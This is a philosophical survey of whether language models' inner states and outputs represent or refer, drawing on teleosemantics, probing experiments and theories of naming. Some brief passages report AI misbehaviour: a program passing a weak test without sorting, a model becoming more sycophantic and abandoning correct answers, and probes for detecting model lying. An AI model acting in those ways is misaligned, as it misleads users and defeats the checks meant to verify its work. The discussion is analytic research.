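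So the child's belief keeps its content, but for reasons that may not apply to a rated chatbot. The concepts in her belief, or the mechanism that produced them, must sometimes have succeeded for a reason other than somebody's approval, but she need not test every belief herself. A network might also meet this requirement if its training included such successes.

### Code that must run and proofs that must check

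Some kinds of training score a model's answers with automatic checks rather than anyone's opinion. A model that writes a program may be rewarded only if the program passes a set of tests, and one that writes a formal proof only if a proof checker, a program that applies the rules of logic, accepts every step. Shapira and colleagues contrast such cases with ratings. If a wrong answer does well on an automatic check, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward model that scores a sycophantic answer highly may simply have learned what raters prefer.

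A badly specified test brings back the problem of properties that always occur together. Suppose the only test for a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 regardless of its input will pass, so the test does not favour sorting over printing those three numbers. If the test uses a hundred random lists, practically the only way to pass is to sort. States that carry information about what a program will do when it runs would then help to earn the reward, even if every programmer expected the program to fail.

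Each kind of check has its own way of letting a wrong answer through.

| Training signal | What decides the score | How a wrong answer could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | What raters believe and like | Raters share a mistake or enjoy agreement |
| Written answer key | A match with the key | The key contains a mistake |
| Tests of a program | What the program does on the test inputs | The tests leave out the cases where it fails |
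| Proof checker | The rules of a formal system | The formal statement is not the one people meant |
| Robot's task | Whether a sensor registers success | The sensor registers success when the task has failed |

A score may be independent of opinion without depending on anything outside language. Whether a proof is valid depends only on its symbols and the rules of the system, much as the position on an Othello board depends only on the list of moves and the rules of the game. Training with a proof checker could therefore favour states that represent which steps are valid. Those states could be wrong even if everyone agreed with them, but their function would be world-involving only if facts about formal systems count as facts about the world. A score based on running a program also depends on a physical machine, and if the program has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C, the score depends on the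 weather too.

The effects of such training may also be limited to the kind of task it covers. Learning to write programs that run gives a model no obvious reason to track Poland's capital, or to contradict a user who is wrong about it. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during its final stage of training, which used outcomes that a program could verify. Its tendency to agree with users' opinions on politics and philosophy rose by 11.7 percentage points, and it abandoned correct answers in 67.9 per cent of cases, up from 63.8. The first result is not a loss of accuracy, because opinions do not have checkable answers, but neither result suggests that learning to get checked answers right carries over to the rest of what a model says.

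### Adding a camera or a body

Training a model on images may not be enough to make its states about the things pictured. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions by giving matching pairs similar vectors. The photographs of dogs came from cameras pointed at real dogs, so CLIP's states can carry information about dogs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear standard of success in its training beyond the matching itself, and they doubt that its states have functions involving the world.

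The same doubt applies to a dog classifier that learns from labelled photographs. A labeller will make few mistakes with clear photographs, but her judgement is still the standard for training, as a rater's is.

Other systems connect an image-processing network to a trained language model whose weights stay fixed. The connection turns pictures into vectors that the language model can use. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the language model's states keep whatever content they already had, and the pictures add none.

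Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily give the model's states new functions. In SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, a language model breaks a request, such as help with a spilled drink, into steps like finding a sponge and picking it up, and a separate controller moves the robot. If the robot drops the sponge, the language model's weights don't change. The robot's success isn't why any of the model's states have persisted, so the robot's movements don't give those states new functions.

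In their more recent discussion, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish such systems from vision-language-action models, in which a single training process connects images, instructions and movements. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. The training data include the robot's readings of its own position and records of its movements. They argue that at least some of these models' states persist because those states help the robot choose actions with the right results.

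Whether training on outcomes ties a model's states to the facts depends on how the training calculates the score. Suppose a model learns to pick up a cup by copying a person's demonstrations. Its loss measures how far its movements differ from the person's, so a movement that misses the cup by a centimetre may have a very small loss, while one that picks up the cup in a different way may have a large loss. Success affects this training only through the choice of demonstrations, much as truth affects ratings only through what the raters believe.

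Suppose instead that the robot makes its own attempts and receives a reward when the cup leaves the table. If the robot's state represents the cup as being in the wrong place, the robot will usually miss the reward, whatever anyone believes about the cup. The model responds to pixels as a means of responding to the cup, so its state could satisfy even Neander's condition. A state that tracks the Moon only to predict a clerk's records does not satisfy that condition.

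Cojocariu would still deny that the robot's states are grounded, because grounding on this view requires a series of encounters that matter to the organism, and adding a camera to a system that trains on huge batches of data does not provide them. The main teleosemantic theories do not require such experience, and on those theories the robot could have a state about the position of a cup. But if the same network also answers questions about Poland, picking up cups would not have tested the states behind those answers. Their content would still depend on what training on texts and ratings had selected them for.

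## What can experiments on a network's inner states show about their content?

Training can favour states that track where a cup is or which city is a capital, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has such a state. They can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again on the same input, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain.

### Reading, removing and correcting a plural

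In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, if the network uses the information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these three tests as building blocks for different theories of content, not as a new theory.

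Millière and Buckner apply the tests to grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Perhaps some pattern inside the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

To test for information, researchers record the activations for many sentences, label each sentence "singular" or "plural", and train a probe on some of them. They then try the probe on the rest. Harding measures the result by mutual information:

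*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

*Z* is the subject's grammatical number, *h* is the pattern of activations, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. If half the subjects are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss is at least the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *h* is known, so an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that *h* carries at least 0.8 bits of information about *Z*.

A very powerful probe might succeed by memorising words. To check for this, researchers can assign the labels to words at random and train the same kind of probe again. If it can learn the random labels too, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

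To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove it and check whether the model's choice of verb gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that before the removal the model gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it gives each 50 per cent afterwards, it was probably relying on the information about number. If it gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the answer may be worse, but the experiment has disturbed tense and left number alone.

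It is hard to remove information about one property without disturbing others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. In Harding's example, a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". Removing information about grammatical number might also disrupt the model's information about which words belong together, and the model would then fail for a different reason. Researchers can guard against this by checking that probes for other properties still give the same results, and by comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size to the activations.

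To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a case where the model makes a mistake. Suppose it puts a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads the activations as plural. The researchers change the activations until the probe reads them as singular, leaving other information intact. Millière and Buckner say that if the model then chooses a singular verb, this is defeasible evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. If the probe had read the original activations as singular, the mistake would more likely have come from how later layers used the information.

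### Where a theory of function comes in

The current in a doorbell's wire would pass the tests for information and use. A meter on the wire shows whether someone is pressing the button, and cutting the wire stops the bell from ringing. But the current may be only a link in a causal chain, transmitting an effect without being about anything. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that showing that an activation pattern carries information and affects the output does not show that the pattern can be correct or incorrect.

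Harding's third test is about errors, but it doesn't settle the question by itself because it requires a standard for when the output has improved. Suppose damp makes the doorbell's current flow when nobody is at the door. Stopping the current improves the output only if the bell is supposed to ring for visitors and not for damp.

The same question arises about verb agreement. People writing in a hurry sometimes put "The keys to the cabinet is". Suppose 60 out of 100 writers in a collection of texts did so. A model that gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.4 has an average loss of about 0.67 on their next word. If researchers change its state so that it gives "are" 0.9 and "is" 0.1, the loss rises to about 1.42. The change improves the model's grammar but worsens its predictions, so whether the model had made an error depends on what it was supposed to do.

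Harding deals with this by stipulating the task. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain why a model fails at grammar, and it lets researchers proceed without first solving the vector grounding problem. But a stipulated task cannot show that a state has original content, because the standard comes from the researcher. Williams recommends a similar kind of experiment but takes the standard from the model's training history. This requires a theory of function, and different theories may supply different standards for the same experimental results.

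In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the requirement of misrepresentation and concludes that a test for whether something is a representation need not mention error. Instead, a state must carry information the system can exploit, and exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. A person who lines up a map of Toronto with the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, using the same map that gets someone else home. Yetman leaves error out of the test because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on the representation itself.

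That may be right about whether a state has content, but it helps less with what the content is. The map is accurate whichever of the two people has it, and we can say so only because we know what would make it inaccurate. Yetman leaves open what language models represent, including whether they represent anything beyond text.

### From Poland to Warsaw

The vector that turns countries into capitals illustrates what an intervention can establish and what it leaves open. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied it mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards, using a list of 248 countries and territories. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top prediction was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw"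 by the end of layer 19. Between those two points, one part of the network had added the vector to the activations.

The researchers copied that vector into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. Without the vector, the model would continue the pattern with "China". When the vector replaced the normal output of several later layers, "Beijing" became the top prediction. They did the same for two other tasks, capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense.

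| Task | Right word became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

For capitals, the right city typically moved from about tenth place to about third. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involved countries that rarely appeared in the model's training text.

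The vector clearly affects the output, and it works for many different countries. But the same mechanism also handles capitalisation, where it relates strings of letters such as "silver" and "Silver". It is therefore as suitable for relating words as for relating the things they name, so its use on countries does not show whether it relates the countries themselves or their names.

In a later study, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) separated meaning from spelling in the language model Llama-2-7b. Some of the model's attention heads copy exact words, while others copy roughly what words mean. The researchers used the weights of the meaning-copying heads to filter the model's activations and then did sums such as Athens − Greece + China. The nearest word was the right one 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent without the filter.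 Filtering with the word-copying heads worked better for sums about word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

In this model, the relation between countries and capitals shows up most clearly in a part of the activation space that leaves out spelling. That counts against the idea that the relation holds only between strings of letters. But it could still be a relation between patterns of use, since how people use the words "Greece" and "Athens" isn't a matter of spelling either. The study also measured only how the activations were arranged and did not test whether changing them would change the model's answers.

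### Moving Tokyo

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations. Other researchers had found that a linear probe could read the rough location of a named place from a model's activations, but critics had dismissed this as mere correlation. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion weights. They trained some of the probes to minimise distance over the surface of the globe, because 180° east and 180° west are the same place but would otherwise count as far apart.

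Chen and colleagues then shifted the activations for a city such as Tokyo so that the probe's reading moved closer to the true coordinates or further from them, and tested how well the model could name the city's country. According to Williams, performance fell sharply when the activations were moved away from the right coordinates and improved by much less when they were moved closer, though both effects were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learn an internal model of space and use it.

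The harm shows that the models were using something in those activations, but it is less clear that they were using location. The word "Tokyo" occurs in texts about Japan, so moving its activations away from Tokyo's coordinates may also move them away from whatever the model has learned about which words appear near "Tokyo". In Harding's terms, the experiment would have to show that the intervention left this information about word co-occurrence unchanged.

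### Williams's test

Williams raises that objection and another. The two models had learned only to predict missing or following words, so Williams thinks their success should be measured by how probable they make the actual text, not by how often they name the right country. Williams therefore proposes that researchers adjust the layout of a model's activations in two ways, once to match the real world more closely and once to match the statistics of words, and see which adjustment helps the model more.

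The comparison is possible only where facts and word statistics differ. Williams suggests Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and Nigeria, whose largest city is Lagos but whose capital is Abuja. Researchers could move the activations for "Canberra" until the vector from "Australia" to "Canberra" matched the vector from "France" to "Paris", or they could move the activations for "Sydney" in the same way instead.

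If the layer works by matching real capitals, making it match the facts more closely should improve the model's predictions more than making it match which names occur together. If it works by matching which names occur together, the reverse should hold. For a model trained on human ratings, Williams would run the same comparison but count true answers instead of probable ones. The same experiment could support different conclusions about two models because their training gave them different tasks.

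This experiment is much better than using a probe to read off a map, because it tests rival contents against each other. But it can rule out only a crude statistic, how often two names occur together. Sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" presumably end most often with "Canberra", so this finer statistic agrees with the facts. A result favoring Canberra would therefore not distinguish the facts from the finer statistic, or from what most writers believe. To do that, researchers would need a case like Poland's quiet change of capital, where nearly everyone who writes about the subject is wrong.

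In practice, an adjustment may also do more damage simply because it moves the activations further, or into a region they never normally occupy. The two adjustments would have to be similar in size before anyone could compare the gains.

### Probes for truth

Some researchers have looked for a state that tracks whether a statement is true. They give a model statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain", and train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. As Millière and Buckner report, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested such probes on negations of the training statements and found that the probes did worse than chance.

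Scoring below chance is more revealing than guessing. Suppose a probe has actually learned to detect whether the names in a sentence usually go together. "Paris is not the capital of France" contains names that do, so the probe wrongly calls it true. "Paris is not the capital of Spain" contains names that don't, so the probe wrongly calls it false. Truth and familiarity had coincided in plain positive statements, just as dogs and grass coincided in the classifier's photographs, but in these negated statements they did not. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves suggested that a probe might detect something like whether a sentence is a simple positive one of the kind found on Wikipedia.

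*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions their conclusion, hypothesising that the result depends more on the model than on the probe. It trains probes on positive statements about six topics and tests them on the negations of those statements, using Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. If the hypothesis is right, we can infer little about other models from a failure in one. But the experiment counts a probe as generalising if it does better than chance, and a probe that does only slightly better could be tracking something that only partly overlaps with truth.

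Role-play is a harder test because a model may have to assert what it would otherwise deny. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight linear probes for truth, lying or deception on conversations in which the model plays characters whose claims contradict the facts. One of the probes, trained on bare factual statements, can perform poorly when the same kind of statement appears in a chat. A state that the probe classifies as "true" might track the facts, what the character would say, or what suits the conversation. If these always agree in the training set, the training cannot determine which one the probe follows.

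These failures show that the label on a probe comes from the researcher, and the activations may carry some other property that happened to correlate with that label. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues allowed for this, many apparent similarities between different models disappeared. Anyone who searches a large network for a direction that fits a label faces the same risk. The failures don't show that models lack a state about truth, because a probe can miss a state that is there.

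### Is a causal mediator enough?

Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence from researchers who claim to have found representations in the brain, because causal mediators often explain as much as representations would. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary of the argument, this evidence should depend partly on how higher-level operations consume the brain state.

For grammar, this would mean testing whether the pattern affects more than the verb. If it also led the model to use "they" rather than "it" in the next sentence, and made "both" or "several" more likely, then the model would be using it as information about a plural subject in quite different operations. If it only made "are" more likely, one could describe it as a switch for "are" without mentioning the subject.

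Yetman gives a reason to prefer the representational explanation when there are many such uses. Someone could describe how a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by listing its muscle movements, but they would need a new list if a fence were in the way. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers both routes. Krakauer and Ramsey could reply that a mediator can have many effects too. But they would then have to explain why all these effects suit plural subjects, and the natural answer is that training kept the effects because they suited plural subjects. That answer is most of what a teleosemantic theorist means by saying that the pattern represents a plural.

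Kenneth Aizawa, in the same collection of papers, objects to starting with a search for a state that covaries with something. Scientists often posit things they cannot observe because these would best explain what they do observe, and he thinks they may posit representations on the same grounds.

### Neurons, directions and distances

Researchers running any of these experiments assume that they have picked out the right vehicle. The obvious candidate is a single unit, usually called a neuron. Another is a direction, which can be spread over many neurons. Suppose that later layers read a property by multiplying one neuron's activation by 0.6 and another's by 0.8 and adding the results. Activations of 3 and 4 give a reading of 5, and so do activations of 5 and 2.5, so the reading along the direction can stay the same when the individual activations change. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in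 Claude 3 Sonnet is a direction of this kind.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that we should not expect a single answer. Directions carry content, and so do the distances between activations. An attention head compares vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, so how close two vectors are affects what the network does next. Mallory thinks a relation between two states can represent a relation between two things only if some operation uses the relation between the states. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of separate words, so the distances between those vectors would not represent anything in it. Mallory also distinguishes what a network's weights store from what its passing activations carry.

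### A neuron for dogs and tax forms

Some neurons are mixed, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which poses a puzzle for theories of content. If a neuron responds to text about dogs and to text about tax forms, it might mean *dog or tax form*, have two contents, or have none.

A theorist who looks only at what causes the neuron to respond will be drawn to the disjunction, as Dretske's definition of information was with dogs and foxes. But this disjunction is different. Nobody is tempted to call the response to tax forms a mistake, since the neuron may have helped the model to predict both kinds of text. What matters on a theory like Millikan's is what later layers do with it. Suppose it works together with two other neurons:

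| Text about | Mixed neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tax forms | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Later layers can compute a score for dogs by adding the first two activations and subtracting the third, which gives 2 for dogs and 0 for tax forms. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives a score for tax forms, which is 0 for dogs and 2 for tax forms. The network always distinguishes the two subjects, and no later layer does anything that would suit a dog-or-tax-form. The patterns across all three neurons have determinate contents, and the mixed neuron contributes to both much as the letter *d* contributes to "dog" and "deduction". In this case it seems best to say that the neuron has no content of its own.

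The answer would differ for other arrangements. An experimenter could raise the neuron's activation in a text about pets and in a text about accounts. If this made words about barking more likely in the first and words about refunds more likely in the second, the neuron would resemble an ambiguous word, with two contents and the context selecting between them. If it made both sets of words more likely everywhere, later layers would be using it as a sign that one or the other was coming, and the disjunction would be a reasonable description of its content. If a neuron's positive values go with one subject and its negative values with another, the two ranges can count as two vehicles, so this test is unnecessary.

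Harding points out that one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties at once, even unrelated ones. If researchers can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, the pattern has two contents that they can study separately. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention separates them, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the pattern represents.

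### When the agent keeps notes

Engineers also build agents by connecting a language model to tools, databases and a memory, so some of the vehicles are outside the network. Suppose an agent that looks after a house writes "boiler serviced in March" in a file and reads it months later to decide when to book the next service. Anyone can read this state without a probe and change it with a text editor. If changing "March" to "May" makes the agent book the service two months later than it otherwise would, the agent uses the note.

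The words in the note have derived content, because they mean what English speakers use them to mean. But the agent is both the producer and the consumer of the note. If training had rewarded such agents for booking services at the right time, the note could also have a function in that arrangement, and it would have the same function if the agent had written it in a code that no person could read.

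If the whole agent is treated as the thing that represents, its representations may also have to fit together. Sprevak and Fallon describe an argument by Shea that an agent's representations have to be in some sense coherent, and that the agent needs a mechanism for keeping them so. If the file lists March and a state in the network leads the agent to tell its owner May, the file and the state can each have a content by itself. But an agent in Shea's sense would need some way to notice and resolve the conflict. So even good evidence about one note or one direction may not be enough to establish what the whole agent represents.

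### Contents we have no word for

A probe can find only the properties that researchers have labelled. The first linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed because the network tracked "mine" and "yours" instead. This was easy to fix because people have those concepts too. Harding expects that some of the properties in a network will be "alien", at least at first glance, and will not reduce to any concept we already have. Researchers can look for these properties by studying the layout of the activations without labels, or by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and looking for something they share.

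The theories of content allow such states. A frog has no use for our distinction between flies and other small edible insects, and people did not need the category *frog food* before they studied frogs. On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content depends on the conditions that explain its past success, whether or not anyone has a word for them.

It is hard to tell whether a state has an unfamiliar content or has a familiar one and makes many errors. Suppose a state responds to most dogs, some mops and a certain kind of rug. It may be a poor detector of dogs, or a good detector of something that people have never had reason to name. Harding's test for misrepresentation can help. Researchers change the state whenever a mop activates it, so that it no longer signals a dog. If the network then performs its task better, the mops were probably errors. If it performs worse, the state probably never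 represented dogs.

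## Can a model's words refer even if its inner states do not?

Most people who use a language model see only its words, and those words might be about things even if nothing inside the model is. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a page about Shakespeare blowing into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though no state of the photocopier is about him.

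Whether a model's words refer matters to anyone checking what it writes. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, consider a model that writes a biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If "Peano" in that text refers to nobody, we cannot call the accurate sentences true and the inaccurate ones false.

### Names with a history

On Saul Kripke's account, a name gets its reference when someone introduces it, for example when parents name a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. Someone who learns the name "Richard Feynman" this way can refer to Feynman without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other physicists. Such views are called externalist because they make reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

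In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke repeats it. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their trail would not be about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him.

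Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may be like Luke's. The model is trained on words that people had already used to refer to things, and that history of use may be enough for the model's own words to refer. By the same reasoning, the octopus's signal for "coconut" could refer to coconuts, because the octopus copied it from castaways who used it to refer to them.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. If John developed a complication of syphilis and two other people did not, the fact that only John had untreated syphilis helps explain why. Similarly, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the imaginary look-alike, because XYZ played no part in that history.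 But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample anyone has called water contained oxygen, so both are part of the word's history.

Dretske dealt with water and oxygen by asking how a learner would respond to rust or air. Someone who relies on history alone cannot give this answer, because it depends on what speakers can tell apart. Ostertag also considers the reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also call drinking water "water", and even in the laboratory they mean different things by the word in different experiments. Speakers would have to defer only to the uses that mean pure H₂O, and history alone does not explain how they do so.

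This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference. But a model does not have to fix the reference of "water". People have already fixed it, by whatever means, and the model only has to inherit it. Ostertag can reply that, on Kripke's own account, inheriting a reference takes more than a causal link.

### Does inheriting a name take an intention?

Kripke noticed that someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. The new use has a causal link to the emperor but does not refer to him. Kripke therefore thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if reference did not require deferring to other people's usage. But Ostertag doubts that either condition holds. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*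 goes further, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires and that deference cannot take their place.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) assumes that language models have no intentions or other mental states, but still concludes that the names they produce refer. Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, without intending each time to match earlier speakers. So a later use refers as long as the speaker does not intend to depart from the established use, and a system without intentions meets that condition trivially.

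Learning a name is more demanding, because something has to connect the learner's future uses with other people's past ones. In people, an intention makes this connection. Koch argues that the design of the training makes it in a language model, since training makes the model use words as they occur in its training text. Kripke required the intention in order to rule out cases like the aardvark. Koch thinks we can also rule them out by building a system that does not depart from established use, though engineers could build one that does depart from it.

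But many names have more than one established use. "Napoleon" is also the name of a pig in *Animal Farm*, and a model learns from texts about both the pig and the emperor. A person's intention can settle which one she is talking about, and for a model the context might settle it. If the prompt concerns Snowball and the windmill, the output presumably depends mainly on what the model learned from texts about the pig. If a prompt mixes the two, the name's reference may be indeterminate.

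Koch's conclusion is about whether the words refer, not whether the model itself does. This makes it easier to accept, since the photocopier doesn't refer to anyone either. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of the older view that names refer by way of descriptions. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's reliance on the causal theory needlessly controversial. In a reply, Koch defends the Kripkean approach against Green's alternative, which is inspired by J. L. Austin.

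Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join human chains of communication and bases the meaning of their outputs on what their designers intended. That would make a chatbot's words more like state Q in the drinks machine, whose content depended on its owners' purposes. But designers rarely have a particular name in mind, so their intention would have to be general, such as for the system to produce English. The reference of "Peano" would then still depend on how English speakers have used it.

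Inheritance also works better for some words than for others. Baggio and Murphy point out that externalists usually discuss names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is harder to say what the history of "democracy" leads back to. "Here" is harder still, because its history supplies a rule for using the word but doesn't determine which place it refers to, and it is unclear where a language model is. Baggio and Murphy also reject the externalist picture because they hold that it is people who refer, rather than words.

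### Words that people copy because they work

On Millikan's theory of language, words can have meaning without an intention behind every use. A word, like a heart, has a function because of what earlier instances did. People keep reproducing the word because earlier uses did something that benefited both speakers and hearers. A statement's function, for example, is to produce true beliefs in hearers, and it has that function even when nobody believes it. Its truth conditions come from how sentences of its kind had to match the world for hearers to benefit.

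Jumbly Grindrod applies this account to language models, arguing that a model's sentence can have meaning without a mental state behind it if it belongs to the same line of reproduction as the sentences people use. Grindrod thinks a model's words do belong to that line, because the model produces them as a result of analysing how people have used them, and people used them that way because of the words' functions. The ants' trail does not belong to it, because its shapes match English words only by coincidence.

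Grindrod does not extend this to a model that picks each word based only on the word before it, because such a model's analysis is too shallow for the functions of words to explain its choices. Lederman and Mahowald disagree with him about single words. They imagine a program that copies random words from its training text. If it copies "Shakespeare", they say, the copy refers to the poet, just as a photocopy of the word would.

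Millikan's definition of function seems to support Lederman and Mahowald. It requires an item to be a copy of earlier items and to exist partly because of what they did. The random program's "Shakespeare" meets both conditions, since the word was there to copy only because people found it useful. A parrot's "hello" probably meets them too. Attributing a function to it need not be a mistake, as long as we don't conclude that the parrot is greeting anyone, but the example shows that a system has to do very little for its words to have inherited functions.

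Grindrod also compares models with people who use the name of someone long dead. We can pass on what others have written about Aristotle, but we cannot meet him and add something new. In Grindrod's view, a model is in this position with everything it names.

### What makes 550 a credit score?

Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to SmartCredit, the network that gave Lucie a score of 550. Like Koch, they ask about an output, but this output is a number rather than a word the network has copied from people's writing. They argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that theorists should replace the specifically human parts with something more general.

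Cappelen and Dever begin with a Kripke-style history for the predicate "high risk". Nobody introduces the score by pointing at a risky borrower, as parents name a baby, so the natural substitute is SmartCredit's training on the human assessors' scores. But the output also has to apply the predicate to Lucie. To explain how it does so, they turn to teleosemantics and appeal to the output's function.

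A theory of human language can be generalised in many ways, and Cappelen and Dever propose choosing among them by how much knowledge an interpreter could gain. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise the view, whether newly generated text is meaningful depends on what someone could learn by reading it. This allows outputs very unlike human speech to be meaningful. But a bank might learn from Lucie's credit score of 550 both that she is a poor risk and that she probably lives in a certain part of town. Knowledge alone does not settle which of these the score means, so an account of its meaning must still appeal to the training history.

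### A name the model has just made up

A model often produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such a sentence can still inherit its meaning from existing text. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its training text, producing "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful. Its name comes from one text and its structure from another, and the program reliably preserves both.

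The program that picks words at random might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Each word would have its usual meaning, but together they would not make a statement. Reliably producing grammatical sentences is not enough either, since grammatical sentences can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require that a model's output be intelligible as a result of its training text being intelligible. On their account, language models can meet this condition without having beliefs or intentions.

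A newly coined name is harder to explain. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort invoices, calls it "Brindlewick", and later reports, "Brindlewick skips invoices dated 29 February." This looks like a claim about the program, and the program either skips those invoices or doesn't. But nobody used the name "Brindlewick" before the agent did, so the agent cannot have inherited its reference.

One reply is that the agent introduced the name by description. Koch allows that a model could in principle do this, and that users could then pick the name up. The words in "the program that sorts the March invoices" have histories of use, so together they can single out the program. But introducing a name seems to be something a speaker does on purpose, and Koch's substitute for intention covers only names that are already in use. If users adopt the name, their intentions can fix what it refers to,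 but that can't happen while the agent is working overnight and nobody reads its notes.

On Millikan's theory, "Brindlewick" might have a derived function, as a bee dance can even if no bee has danced it before. People have long named the things they make and used those names to talk about them. If the agent has picked up this custom, the new name could get its function from the custom. This seems the most promising way to preserve inheritance, because the custom is inherited even though the name is new. We would still need to explain what links this name to this program, such as the agent's use of the name for the file it created.

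Cappelen and Dever's proposal gives an easier answer. A reader who took "Brindlewick" to name the program could learn that the program mishandles leap days, which counts in favour of reading the name that way. Since the test is what someone could learn, it may not matter that nobody has read the notes yet.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a different solution, which drops the assumption that models lack beliefs and intentions. According to interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If the agent's behaviour makes most sense when we assume it intends "Brindlewick" to name the program, then on this view it does intend this, and the name refers as a person's would. Interpretationism does not require the agent to be conscious or intelligent. Its critics will object that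 an explanation can be useful without being true.

### False sentences without false states

In Williams's example, Poland quietly changes its capital, and a base model still produces the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". If the model's words have inherited their usual reference, the sentence is false. But the state that led to the last word may have represented only that a word such as "Warsaw" was coming, in which case the state was correct. The output would then be false although nothing in the model is mistaken, as when a photocopier copies a page with an error on it.

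We can therefore check a model's statements against the facts without first finding out what its inner states represent. But whether a statement is true or false is not by itself evidence of whether any inner state represents the world correctly. It is also harder to accuse a model of lying, because a lie normally conflicts with what the speaker believes. A model whose words refer but whose inner states are not about the world could say false things without holding any conflicting belief.

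What the words refer to also does not help explain why the model produced them. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. If the trails happened to match an encyclopedia letter for letter, this model could end up with the same weights as one trained on the encyclopedia, like the two networks trained on dogs and robot dogs. On the historical view, only the encyclopedia-trained model's answers would be about Peano or anything else.

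Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that models' words refer partly through chains of communication, which suit proper names, and partly through the models' inner organisation, which suits colours. These two routes might give a word different referents. If the state behind a model's use of "red" also responded to descriptions of orange things, the model might call a tangerine red. Its sentence would be false by the public meaning of "red", even if the state had come to represent a wider range of colours and was correct about the tangerine.

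Interpretationism does not require each belief to have its own vehicle. On this view, if the agent insists that Brindlewick handles leap days correctly, and keeps acting accordingly, it may have a false belief about the program even if no neuron or direction inside it has that content.
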